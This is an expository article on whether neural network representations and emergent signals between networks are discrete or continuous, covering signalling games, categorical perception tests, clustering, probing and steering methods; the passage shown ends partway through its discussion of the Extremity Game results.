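# Discrete and continuous structure in neural network representations and emergent communication

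## What does it mean for a representation or a signal to be discrete?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous layer's list by multiplying and adding its entries, using weights learned in training. The numbers are called activations, and the list that a layer produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called activation space. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) gives 4,096 as a common size for representations in language models.

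Nothing in this arithmetic calls for categories. Activations can take any value, and a small change in one layer ordinarily makes a small change in the next. Yet a language model, a network that predicts text, starts and ends with separate units. Its text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds an update to that vector. After the last layer, as Mabrok sets out, the model scores every token *t* against the current vector *h*:

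ℓ_t(*h*) = ⟨*w_t*, *h*⟩ + *b_t*

Here each token has its own vector *w_t* and number *b_t*, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model always outputs the top-scoring token, the formula divides the last activation space into regions that each belong to one token. The model's input and output therefore both consist of separate units, while the space between them is continuous and may or may not fall into categories of its own.

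### Signals between networks

The same uncertainty applies to the signals that networks invent for one another. In a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, one player knows something and sends a message to another player, who has to act on it. Researchers have had deep neural networks play such games since about 2016. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes a typical round. The sender network receives a list of numbers that describes an object, say a red circle, and produces a message. The receiver network gets the message together with several candidate objects, including the red circle, and picks one. A correct pick earns both networks a reward, which a training procedure uses to adjust their weights. The messages mean nothing at first, but they acquire meaning over many rounds because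 the pair can only score well if certain messages become associated with certain objects.

A sender's message space is the set of signals it could produce. This set may be 26 letters, all strings of five letters, every point on a plane, or every sound a loudspeaker can make.

In another common version, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the sender's input from the message alone. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *ELCC*, a collection of invented languages from such experiments, call this the reconstruction game and compare its receiver to part of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a single network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. The sender corresponds to the encoder, the first half of the network, which compresses the input. The message corresponds to the middle layer, and the receiver to the decoder, the second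 half, which restores the input. Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, treat signalling games in general this way. In one version of their game, fifty numbers describe ten objects by five properties each, ten more mark the rule for choosing an object (the largest, say, or the darkest), and all of this has to pass through a message of two numbers.

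The match is looser when the receiver has information of its own. A receiver that can already see the candidates needs only enough information to tell them apart, so the message may leave out most of the sender's input. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) points out that two networks distinguishing pairs of photographs might need only two symbols, if they compare a shallow feature such as brightness. Such a code would be discrete but would have no word for an object category such as "dog".

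The autoencoder comparison does show that a message and a representation can be the same kind of thing. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that if the sender passes a vector of continuous numbers to the receiver, that vector amounts to another layer of activations in a larger network containing them both. During training, the receiver's errors can then flow back through the message and correct the sender directly. A symbol from a fixed list blocks that flow because an "A" can't be moved slightly towards a "B". Engineers therefore need workarounds such as the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the symbol with a smooth approximation during training. Lazaridou and Baroni consider the blockage an advantage because each network then has no access to the other's internals and must treat the other as part of its environment, as people do with one another. In their view, the simulation needs this separation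 to be one of separate agents.

Most researchers have studied communication through discrete symbols. Boldt and Mortensen included only systems with a discrete channel in their collection, which excluded only a small number of studies in which networks communicate by sketches or speech-like sounds. Much of this literature therefore assumes discreteness, and Lan and colleagues took this observation as their starting point. An experiment that allows only symbols cannot show that networks would develop them without that restriction.

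### Why human language raises the question

To compare human language with the calls and dances of animals, the linguist Hockett (1960) listed thirteen "design features" in *The Origin of Speech* that he held to be common to all human languages. Discreteness is one of them. He noted that the human voice can make an enormous variety of sounds, but any one language uses only a small set of ranges of sound, and the differences between these ranges are "functionally absolute". For example, a pronunciation between "pin" and "bin" is an unclear version of one of them rather than a third word, and the hearer works out from context which was meant or fails to understand. Hockett contrasted this with the way people raise their voices in anger, which can vary by any degree, and with the dance of the honeybee, which is faster the nearer the nectar is.

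Meanings, like sounds, can be continuous. *Discrete and systematic communication in a continuous signal-meaning space* (Chen, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colour. The spectrum is continuous, but words such as "red", "orange" and "yellow" divide it into categories. A speaker who names a colour therefore uses a discrete word to express a continuous meaning in a continuous medium.

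One criticism of Hockett's list is that much of language is graded. In *Beyond Hockett’s ‘Design Features of Language’*, Pleyer, Perlman and colleagues point to gestures, tone of voice, and the drawn-out vowel when someone describes a "slooow" event. If they are right, and the examples are hard to dispute, then only some elements of language are discrete. A network's code could therefore combine discrete units with continuous variation and be just as much like language.

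### Three senses of "discrete"

Hockett's passage on "pin" and "bin" mixes a fact about what speakers produce with one about how hearers respond. Studies of networks add a third, about what the channel permits. It helps to give each fact its own name.

A code has a *finite alphabet* if the sender can transmit, or the network can store, only items from a fixed list. Such a code is discrete by construction, before training starts, so its discreteness is not evidence of anything the network has learned. The tokens of a language model are discrete in this sense.

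A code has *clustered occupancy* if the space allows any value but the points the network produces form clusters separated by gaps. Hockett's small set of sound ranges is a claim of this type. Lan and colleagues also use this sense when they explain discreteness as words forming clusters in acoustic space, as do Chen and colleagues when they call a signalling system highly discrete if its signals fall clearly into distinct groups. However, clusters among the representations may simply repeat clusters among the inputs. A network that has received only photographs of cats and of lorries could show two clusters without having formed any categories, because it never received an input intermediate between the two.

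A *stepwise response* is a property of whatever reads the code, whether a receiver or the later layers of the same network. As a signal moves smoothly from one cluster to another, the reader's interpretation stays the same for most of the way and then switches abruptly. "Functionally absolute" describes this behavior. To detect it, an experimenter has to supply in-between signals that the sender may never produce. Psychologists study a related effect in people called categorical perception, in which listeners tell two sounds apart more easily when a category boundary lies between them. Whether a response looks stepwise also depends on which output the experimenter measures. When a language model's final vector crosses the border between two tokens' regions, the top-scoring token changes abruptly, but the probabilities of both tokens change smoothly.

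Authors do not always say which sense of "discrete" they intend, so two papers that both report a discrete code may have found different things. Chen and colleagues measure clustering, and note that earlier work on human communication measured discreteness by asking people to rate signals or by running categorical perception tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose a sender has to convey the day of the week, and each message is a pair of numbers that can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each day has its own centre, and the seven centres are spaced evenly, in order, around a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring centres are 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.87 apart. The sender places every message within 0.05 of its day's centre. When plotted, the messages form seven tight clusters with wide gaps between them.

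The receiver, however, measures the angle of the incoming point and turns the hand of a dial that goes round once a week. A message at Tuesday's centre puts the hand at noon on Tuesday, and one at Wednesday's centre puts it at noon on Wednesday. A message halfway along the arc between them, which the sender never produces, puts it at the midnight between the two days. Shifting the message by a tenth of the way from one day's centre to the next moves the hand by 2.4 hours, wherever the shift begins. The code therefore has clustered occupancy but no stepwise response.

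Now let the sender report the temperature of a room, with all values between 10 and 30 degrees equally common. It lays its messages along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where 10 degrees sits at one end and 30 at the other, and a thousand readings fill the line evenly. There are no clusters to find. The receiver controls a heater, and turns it off with a probability that depends on the position *x* along the line:

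*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−200(*x* − 0.5)))

The probability is about 2 per cent at 19.6 degrees (*x* = 0.48) and about 98 per cent at 20.4 degrees (*x* = 0.52). Between 10 and 19.6 degrees it changes by less than two percentage points. Somebody who studied only the messages would call this code continuous, while somebody looking only at the heater would say that it has two words, "cold" and "warm".

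Neither code has a finite alphabet, since any point on the plane is a legal message. But a code with a finite alphabet can still be a scale for practical purposes. Suppose the thermometer rounds to the nearest tenth of a degree, which leaves 201 permitted messages, and a pen that draws a temperature chart replaces the heater. The messages are still spread evenly along the line, and the pen still rises and falls gradually.

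Two of the senses are matters of degree. If the scatter around each day grows from 0.05 to 0.43, the seven clusters touch. If the 200 in the heater's formula drops to 5, the probability rises gradually from 8 to 92 per cent over the full length of the line, with no step. There is no natural threshold at which a clump becomes a cluster or a slope becomes a step, so any claim to have found clusters or a step needs a measure and something to compare it with.

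### What is at stake

One reason to care whether representations are discrete is the hope that discrete ones will be easier to interpret. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms that people can understand and check, including what a representation stands for and whether the network's behaviour depends on it. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that symbols help because they lead to testable claims. If a network assigns symbol 5 to two different video clips, this implies that the clips are alike in some respect, and a statistical test can refute that. The fact that two vectors are fairly close together does not by itself imply anything so definite. The argument is sound but limited, because researchers can count symbols without knowing what they mean. Lazaridou and Baroni compare decoding networks' symbol strings to fieldwork on an alien language,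 in which the linguist does not even know where one word stops and the next begins.

The other hope is for compositionality. On the traditional principle, a code is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined (*Compositionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Someone who knows what "book thieves" and "steal" mean, and how English joins a subject to a verb, can understand "book thieves steal" on first hearing it.

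Discrete units do not always combine to form new signals. In Hockett's account of language they do: "tack", "cat" and "act" rearrange the same three meaningless sounds. But Hockett also counted discreteness among the features that gibbon calls share with speech, and a gibbon has only a small, closed stock of calls, which it does not recombine into new ones. A study that finds clusters has therefore not shown that they combine according to a grammar. Combinatorial structure may also be possible without discrete units. The philosopher Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that some representations in the human brain mirror part of the structure of language although the brain does not encode them digitally. Whether or not he is right about brains, a code could have parts without drawing them from a fixed set of discrete symbols.

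The evidence therefore bears on several separate questions. When engineers don't impose an alphabet, do networks' messages still form clusters, and does the receiver's response change abruptly from one cluster to the next? If so, is the cause the task, the training, or clusters already present in the world? When engineers do impose an alphabet, what do they lose, and what kind of code results? Within a single network, does learning to classify inputs separate the representations of different classes, and do language models represent days and numbers as categories or as positions on a curve? Where discrete structure does appear, does it make the network easier to understand, or its code more like a language whose parts combine?

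## How can one test whether a code is discrete?

Engineers build in a finite alphabet, so it needs no test, but clusters and steps have to be tested for. Some of the tests come from psychology and neuroscience, and all of them can suggest categories where there are none.

### Finding clusters

A clustering algorithm sorts points into groups using only their positions. Lan and colleagues applied one called DBSCAN to the messages in their signalling game. When a point has enough neighbours within a distance ε, which the researcher chooses, DBSCAN starts a cluster containing the point and those neighbours. It then adds the neighbours of any member that also has enough, until the cluster stops growing. It treats isolated points as noise. The researcher doesn't choose the number of clusters, so the algorithm may find only one.

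The next step is to check the clusters against known meanings. Lan and colleagues labelled each cluster with the meaning that its points expressed most often, and then calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For a given label and meaning, precision, *P*, is the share of points with the label that have the meaning, and recall, *R*, is the share of points with the meaning that have the label. A perfect match gives an F1 of 1.

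The weekday sender's seven tight clusters have neighbouring centres 0.87 apart. With ε = 0.5, DBSCAN finds all seven, and every day has an F1 of 1. If the sender halves all its numbers and the receiver doubles them, the pair communicates exactly as well as before, but the centres are only 0.43 apart, and the same ε puts all the messages into one cluster. That cluster can carry only one day's label. That day has a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.25. The other six days score 0, and the average drops to 0.04. A clustering result therefore means little unless it holds over a range of ε values or the researcher sets ε in proportion to the overall spread of the messages.

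F1 can also be too high. If the sender used two separate clusters for Tuesday, both would get the label "Tuesday" and the score would still be 1. F1 also doesn't measure variation within a cluster. A sender could shift each message slightly according to the hour of the day, and a precise receiver could read the hour from the shift. The code would then combine seven discrete units with a continuous quantity, but F1 would measure only the units.

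A high score may only reflect clusters among the inputs, as with the photographs of cats and lorries. The usual check is to run the same inputs through an untrained network, whose weights are still random, because it already tends to turn similar inputs into similar outputs. Lan and colleagues plotted an untrained network's messages beside a trained one's, but gave F1 scores only for trained networks. A numerical comparison would have to account for scale, because an untrained network's messages may all lie in a small region, where a fixed ε would merge them whether or not they form groups.

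Lan and colleagues also gave the receiver the average of ten messages from a cluster. If the receiver handles this artificial message as well as a real one, it must be responding to a region of the space and not only to the particular points the sender produces. But a receiver with no steps could also pass this test. With the weekday dial, for instance, the average of ten Tuesday messages still turns the hand to Tuesday.

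### Sliding from one signal to another

To look for a step, an experimenter takes two signals with different meanings, *M*₋₁ and *M*₊₁, and constructs the signals on the straight line between them:

*M_t* = ((1 − *t*)*M*₋₁ + (1 + *t*)*M*₊₁) / 2

As *t* goes from −1 to +1, the signal *M_t* changes from *M_−1* to *M_+1*. The experimenter gives each *M_t* to the receiver and plots the response against *t*. If the response is stepwise, the plot has two flat stretches with a sudden change between them.

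Moving along a straight line between signals can produce an apparent step even when the receiver responds continuously. Suppose an experimenter tests the receiver with the dial by moving in a straight line from Monday's centre to Thursday's, three places further round the circle. The line passes 0.22 from the middle of the circle, where a small change of position makes a large change of angle. The hand therefore makes only 5 per cent of its turn in the first fifth of the path but 53 per cent in the middle fifth, which looks like a soft step when plotted against *t*. Along the arc from Monday to Thursday, the same hand would move at a constant rate. An experimenter who knows where the real signals lie should follow them, and one who doesn't should try several paths.

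The scoring can also create a step. In the game of Lan and colleagues, the receiver outputs a list of numbers, which counts as correct if it is closer to the right object than to any other. So with any one set of objects, an output that drifts gradually from the right object towards another switches from correct to incorrect at a single point. Averaging over many sets of objects makes the step less sharp, but recording the output itself avoids it.

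Averaging across networks can hide abrupt switches, because if each network switches at a different place, the average response slopes gently. Average curves are similarly ambiguous in studies of human speech perception. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* (2025) shows how a shallow curve can come from a listener who gives consistent, graded responses, although researchers have usually read it as a sign of noise. Researchers need the individual responses to tell these explanations apart.

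### Identification and discrimination

The best-known test for categories in human perception comes from an experiment that Alvin Liberman and colleagues published in 1957. They synthesised 14 syllables that ran from /be/ through /de/ to /ge/, with the vowel of "gate", according to *Categorical results do not imply categorical perception* (Hary and Massaro, 1982). The starting frequency of the second formant, one of the resonances of the voice, changed in equal steps from one syllable to the next. Later accounts, including *Categorical Perception* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021), often describe the syllables as a continuum from /ba/ to /da/.

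Listeners did two tasks. In identification, they heard one syllable at a time and called it b, d or g. In discrimination, known as ABX, they heard two different syllables, A and B, then a third, X, and said which of the two was identical to X. This task doesn't appear to require labels, since listeners could use any difference they heard.

Liberman and colleagues proposed that people can tell two speech sounds apart only to the extent that they label them differently. This makes a numerical prediction, which Pollack and Pisoni, in *On the comparison between identification and discrimination tests in speech perception*, set out in 1971. Suppose there are two categories, b and d. The listener labels A as b with probability *p*₁ and B as b with probability *p*₂, and labels each sound independently. If A and B get different labels, the listener chooses the one whose label matches X's. If they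 get the same label, the listener guesses. When X is a repeat of A, the probability of a correct answer is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₁) + ½[*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)]

The opening two terms cover the cases in which A and B get different labels and X gets the same label as A. The last term covers the guesses. Averaging this with the matching expression for trials on which X repeats B gives

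*P*(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Pollack and Pisoni's general formula is 0.5 plus a quarter of the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference between the two labelling probabilities. With two categories, the squared differences are equal, so the formula reduces to the one above.

If listeners call one sound b 95 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent of the time, their predicted score is 0.5 + 0.5(0.05)² = 0.501, which is close to chance. If the figures are 90 and 10 per cent, the predicted score is 0.5 + 0.5(0.80)² = 0.82. The hypothesis therefore predicts that listeners will do well on the second pair and score close to chance on the first, even if both pairs are equally far apart in frequency.

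The experimenter then compares the predicted scores with the real ones. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* (2021) states the classic criterion that perception is categorical when identification predicts discrimination. A listener who scored 70 per cent on the pair within one category would have heard something that the labels do not capture. By contrast, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) includes in the effect a discrimination peak higher than identification predicts, so a listener who matched the prediction exactly would meet only the classic criterion.

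In networks, researchers often measure distance instead of discrimination. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal generate a series of inputs that changes gradually from one category to another, and measure the distance between the representations of neighbouring inputs at each layer. They take a larger distance to mean that the two inputs are easier to tell apart. This depends on an assumption about noise, which their theory makes explicit through Fisher information. Without noise, a precise enough reader could distinguish any two different vectors. Testing discrimination directly avoids this assumption, but accuracy can be too high to show a peak at a boundary. When Cacioli asked language models which of two numbers was larger, four of them had this problem because they were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

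### Why psychologists came to doubt categorical perception

Few speech researchers still accept the conclusion that Liberman's experiment seemed to support. In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) reviews fifty years of work and describes categorical perception as an artifact of the tasks used to test for it. According to McMurray, this work has refuted the strongest forms of the claim and provided little strong evidence for any form of it. Listeners encode sound largely continuously and keep the fine detail, which helps them process speech more flexibly.

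The ABX task itself causes much of the trouble, because a listener has to remember A and B until X arrives, and the memory of a sound fades faster than the memory of a label. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that varied how much people had to remember. The less they had to remember, the better they distinguished sounds within a category, and in the least demanding task their performance was unrelated to the category boundary. Longer pauses between the sounds made the results look more categorical. When experimenters showed colours side by side, the peak at the boundary disappeared. Pollack and Pisoni's algebra supports this reading, because the labelling hypothesis predicts identical scores for ABX and two other discrimination tasks, so any difference in people's scores between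 these tasks must come from the tasks' demands.

Identification has a similar weakness. A listener who must answer "b" or "p" can't report that a sound was a poor example of a "b". Eye movements can reveal differences that the answers don't show. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment where people heard words on a continuum from "beach" to "peach" and clicked on a picture. Even on trials where they clicked on the beach, they looked more at the peach when the sound was slightly closer to "peach". Apfelbaum and colleagues recommend that listeners mark a position on a continuous scale instead of choosing between two answers.

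The average rating is not enough to show whether a listener perceives categories or a continuum, as Hary and Massaro point out in discussing an earlier rating experiment. Near the boundary, a listener who perceives only categories will give some high ratings and some low ones, while a listener who perceives a continuum will give middling ones. Their averages can be the same, but the distributions of their ratings differ. Checking the distribution also works for a network that gives a graded output.

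Hary and Massaro's own experiments show how the choice of sounds can produce the effect. They used tones that resembled a plucked or bowed string, depending on how long the sound took to reach full volume. When this rise time varied from 0 to 80 or 120 milliseconds, people discriminated best among the shortest times and gradually worse among longer ones, with no peak at the boundary between "pluck" and "bow". Hary and Massaro then extended the series in the other direction with tones that started loud and fell. With the extended series, they got the textbook result: labels switched sharply and discrimination peaked where falling tones gave way to rising ones. Yet this series included some of the rising tones that people had perceived continuously in the first one.

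In a further experiment, Hary and Massaro made the task easier by using larger differences and giving feedback. For one pair of falling tones, people answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, close to the 56 per cent predicted from the labels. But people tended to say "same" when in doubt, which lowers the percentage. On *d*′, a measure that largely corrects for this bias, they scored 1.26, compared with the 0 predicted from the labels. They could therefore hear the difference between the two tones within the category, even though this wasn't clear from the percentage.

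This criticism applies only partly to networks. A researcher can read activations directly, so fading memory is not a problem. But a classifier's top-scoring answer is still a forced choice, and a series of inputs can contain an abrupt change that the researcher did not intend. An earlier study of plucked and bowed sounds reported a peak in the middle of the series. Hary and Massaro attribute it to two tones that differed by 26 milliseconds instead of the intended 20.

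### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis tests a hypothesis about the layout of representations as a whole. The researcher measures the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs and compares the resulting table with the table that the hypothesis predicts. Cacioli used it to ask whether language models separate one-digit from two-digit numbers. The continuous hypothesis is that the distance between two numbers grows with the difference between their logarithms:

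*d*(*x*, *y*) = |log *x* − log *y*|

The rival hypothesis adds a fixed boost of 1.0 whenever one number is below 10 and the other is not. With natural logarithms, the two hypotheses make these predictions for the numbers 8 to 11:

| Pair | Log distance | Rank | With boost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.105 | 2 | 1.105 | 3 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.118 | 3 | 0.118 | 2 |
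| 9 and 11 | 0.201 | 4 | 1.201 | 4 |
| 8 and 10 | 0.223 | 5 | 1.223 | 5 |
| 8 and 11 | 0.318 | 6 | 1.318 | 6 |

Cacioli compares tables by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, so the network's distances need not be in the same units as the hypothesis. But here the orders predicted by the two hypotheses differ only in whether 9 is closer to 10 or to 8. The rank correlation between the two columns of predictions is 0.94, so a network that fitted the boosted version perfectly would still correlate at 0.94 with the continuous one. A high correlation with either hypothesis is therefore weak evidence for it over the other, and the two should be judged by the difference between their correlations with the network.

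The rank correlation also doesn't show how large the boost is. Any boost above about 0.012 would produce the same order for these four numbers as a boost of 1.0. To estimate the size, Cacioli also fitted the distances with a regression on log distance, then added a variable for whether the pair crosses the boundary. The significance test for this step is probably too optimistic, because the 136 pairs formed from the numbers 4 to 20 are not independent observations. Each of the 17 numbers belongs to 16 pairs. A permutation test, which shuffles the numbers and recalculates the result thousands of times, accounts for this overlap. Cacioli ran one on the correlations, but it tests whether each hypothesis does better than chance, not whether one does better than the other.

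Even a large and certain boost would not show that there are two clusters, because the representations might lie along a curve at fairly regular intervals, with one longer interval between 9 and 10. No whole number falls inside that interval, so the analysis can't show whether the space there is empty.

### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's representations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the property is a quantity, such as a year, the result is the prediction, and the probe is called a regression probe. If the property is a category, the prediction depends on whether the result is above or below a threshold, so the probe divides activation space with a flat boundary.

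A probe can classify categories successfully even if the network does not represent them. In the thermometer code, for example, the readings evenly fill a line from 10 to 30 degrees. If a researcher labels the readings below 20 degrees "cold" and the rest "warm", a linear probe can score 100 per cent by placing its boundary at the midpoint. It would score just as well if the researcher had set the border at 17 or 23.4 degrees. The categories exist only in the researcher's labels. Testing the probe on new readings would not reveal this, because it would classify those correctly too.

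The same thing happens in real representations. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), Modell found that a language model represents the release dates of songs, films and books along a continuous curve from 1950 to 2020. Because the curve bends through several dimensions, a flat boundary can approximately separate each decade from the rest. A probe for "the 1980s" would therefore do well even though the representation of time is continuous.

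A category probe trained on few inputs can succeed even when the categories are arbitrary. Cacioli trained a probe on 17 vectors, one for each number from 4 to 20, and it perfectly separated the numbers below 10 from the rest. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 17 points under almost any labelling, including a random one.

Regression probes can mislead in the opposite direction. A code might have only seven positions, evenly spaced along a line, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. If the years are equally common, a regression probe that predicts the middle of each decade explains 98 per cent of the variation in the year (1 − 1/7²), although the code cannot distinguish 1981 from 1989. To show that a representation is continuous, the researcher has to check whether the probe also predicts the year within a decade.

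A better way to use category probes is to move the labels and see how the results change. de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*. They replaced the last layer of an image-recognition network with a new classifier and trained only that layer to sort coloured words into between four and nine classes. The training colours came from narrow bands, evenly spaced around the colour circle. They then tested the classifier on the whole circle and noted where it switched from one class to the next. They repeated this procedure many times, shifting the bands slightly each time.

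The borders should move with the bands if the network represents colour as a continuum, as they would for the thermometer, and stay put if it has categories. De Vries and colleagues simulated both outcomes. The actual results overlapped by 74 per cent with the categorical simulation and by 48 per cent with the continuous one, so the network matched neither case but was closer to having categories. Fixed borders could also come from the colour scale itself, since brightness changes along it as well as hue, but the researchers found similar borders when they varied brightness independently.

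### Steering

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the network does. Steering tests for an effect by changing a layer's activations while the network runs, usually by adding a vector, and measuring how the output changes. Modell moved a model's activations along the curve for time, which shifted the release year the model gave for a work. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve.

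Steering can also test for a stepwise response if the experimenter moves the activations in small, equal steps. The later layers respond to a continuous quantity if the year advances a little with each step, and to something more like categories if it stays at 1985 for several steps and then jumps to 1995. The path matters, as it does with signals, because a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve and passes through activations that no real input produces. A very large push in any direction also produces such activations.

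Choosing the right control for a steering experiment can be difficult. Cacioli steered one model along the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the others, and measured the change in the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. Pushes of equal length in ten random directions had much smaller effects, so the result can't be explained by disturbance alone. However, the direction from one-digit to two-digit numbers is also a direction from smaller to larger numbers, so the effect may come from magnitude rather than the boundary. A more informative control would be to steer along the direction that separates numbers below 15 from those above it, which would show how much of the effect occurs where there is no boundary.

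Cacioli's results also show that the layers with the clearest geometry are not necessarily those where steering has the most effect. Steering changed the model's confidence most in early layers and hardly at all in the middle and later layers, where the boundary was clearest in the distances.

### Controls

The most direct safeguard is to repeat the whole test where there should be no effect. Cacioli tested for boundaries at 10 and 100, and also at 15 and 150, where none was expected. Representations are rarely spaced perfectly evenly, so without such controls a researcher cannot tell a boundary from ordinary unevenness. Ideally, the control uses as many inputs as the main test. Cacioli used 17 numbers around 10 but only nine around 15, so the two sets of correlations are not strictly comparable.

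Inputs should also lie close together, including in the region between the supposed categories. A network that receives the names of the seven days of the week will always produce seven points, whether it treats the week as separate items or as a smooth cycle, because there is no day between Tuesday and Wednesday. *Detecting categorical perception in continuous discrimination data* (Boersma and Chládková) cites speech experiments in which many closely spaced sounds, each played once, gave a more reliable measure of categorization than a few sounds repeated many times. The steps between inputs should be equal when measured in the form the network receives, because two numbers that differ by one, such as 9 and 10, can differ by a whole extra character as text.

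The choice of distance measure can create or remove categories. Cosine distance, a common choice, depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their length. The thermometer's messages evenly fill the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so all except the one at zero point in the same direction, and the cosine distance between any two of them is 0. Researchers often subtract the average from every message before an analysis, which shifts the line to run from (−0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0). The cosine distance is then 0 between messages on the same side of the middle and 2, the maximum, between messages on opposite sides, so the evenly filled line appears as two perfect categories. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the same before and after the subtraction. A result that holds for both measures, as Cacioli's did, is much less likely to be an accident of this kind.

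Finally, one trained network is a single observation, because training starts from random weights and a different random seed can lead to a different code. Lan and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks for each version of their game. Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model even once. They can instead test models from several developers, but those models differ in data and design as well as seed, so it is hard to explain why their results differ. With small networks, it is worth publishing each seed's result alongside the average, because borders that are sharp in every network but fall in different places will look gradual once averaged.

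## Do signals become discrete when nothing forces them to?

In 2020, Lan and colleagues trained one network to send another messages made of two numbers, with no fixed symbols and no limit on the values. After training, the sender's messages formed separate clusters, usually one for each instruction. This is the most direct evidence that discrete signals can arise without predefined symbols. The strength of this evidence depends on the game, especially the form in which the sender received its instructions.

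### The function game

Lan and colleagues start from a general type of signalling game that they call a function game. It has a set of contexts, a set of actions and a set of functions, each of which is a rule that picks the right action in any context. A round goes as follows:

1. The program that runs the game picks a function *f* and a context *c*.
2. The sender sees both.
3. The sender produces a message *m*.
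4. The receiver sees *m* and a context *c*′, which may differ from *c*, and chooses an action.
5. The round succeeds if the action is *f*(*c*′), the one that the function picks in the receiver's context.

Someone who phones a friend at the market and asks for the ripest melon is playing a game of this kind. The caller can't see the melons, but the friend can apply the function, "ripest", to whichever ones are there.

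The common game in which a receiver picks an object from a set of candidates is a special case, where the context is the set and the function selects one member. The contexts could also be the players' beliefs, which the function would revise based on information that only the sender has.

### The Extremity Game

The function game that the researchers trained networks on appeared earlier, as the Extremity Game, in *Paying Attention to Function Words* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019). Every object has several measurable properties, such as size and darkness, and the target is always the object with the most or the least of one property. With five properties there are ten functions, such as largest, smallest, darkest and lightest.

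Steinert-Threlkeld designed the game to encourage messages with parts. A natural code would have one sign for the property and another for "most" or "least", and the second sign would work like a grammatical word, with no content until it combines with a property. Steinert-Threlkeld's *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* gives a proof that explains why many earlier games could not produce such words. Suppose that the players talk about a fixed list of states, that messages are sequences of a fixed length, and that the receiver always recovers the right state. Then no two states share a message, so exactly one state is compatible with every sign in a given message. The whole message therefore means no more than "this sign applies and that sign applies", as "red circle" means something that is red and is a circle. "Smallest" doesn't work this way, because no object is smallest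 on its own. Such words become useful when the set of objects changes from round to round.

In the original version, the sender chose two symbols from fixed lists, one as long as the list of properties and the other with two entries. Lan and colleagues replaced both symbols with a single point on a plane.

The contexts also varied. In the shared setting, the receiver sees the sender's objects in a different order. In the non-shared setting, it sees a completely different set, so only the rule can help it, not a description of the sender's target. Strict contexts have ten objects, each the target of exactly one function. Non-strict contexts have five, ten or fifteen objects, and an object may be extreme on several properties or on none. The two settings and four kinds of context (one strict and three sizes of non-strict) make eight combinations.

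With ten objects, the sender receives fifty numbers for their properties and ten for the function. The ten for the function are a one-hot code, in which the number in the function's position is 1 and the other nine are 0. Two hidden layers of 64 units turn this input into the message. The receiver, which is about the same size, takes the message and its own objects and outputs five numbers that should match the target's properties.

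The training error is the average squared difference between those five numbers and the correct ones. The two networks learn together by ordinary backpropagation, which adjusts their weights to reduce this error. The researchers trained each of the eight combinations with 20 random seeds. Each run lasted 5,000 steps of 64 contexts, or 320,000 rounds.

### Messages in clusters

The networks were only moderately good at the game. The receiver's output was closest to the right object in about 28 to 64 per cent of rounds, depending on the condition. The lowest rate was in non-strict contexts with fifteen objects, where guessing would give 7 per cent, and the highest was in strict contexts that both players shared, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

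The clusters, however, matched the functions closely in all but one setting. Lan and colleagues combined 100 contexts with each of the ten functions, collected the 1,000 messages, and clustered them with the DBSCAN algorithm, using a radius of 0.5. The F1 score, which is 1 when clusters and functions match exactly, was close to 1 in seven of the eight settings and 0.54 in the eighth, which had non-shared, non-strict contexts of five objects.

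These two results are compatible if the receiver makes most of the errors. Where F1 is close to 1, the message identifies the function almost without error, so most of the mistakes must occur when the receiver, a small network, has to find the largest or darkest of ten randomly ordered objects and output all its properties. Testing a receiver that is given the function directly would measure how much of the error is unrelated to communication.

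In most settings, receivers also did about as well with the average of ten messages from a cluster as with real messages. The ten messages came from different contexts, so averaging them removes most of any information they contained about particular objects. If accuracy doesn't drop, the receiver wasn't using that information. This matters in the shared setting, where a sender could have described the target ("large and fairly dark") instead of naming the rule. A high F1 score alone would not exclude a code that named the rule and added some description within each cluster, but the averaging test largely does.

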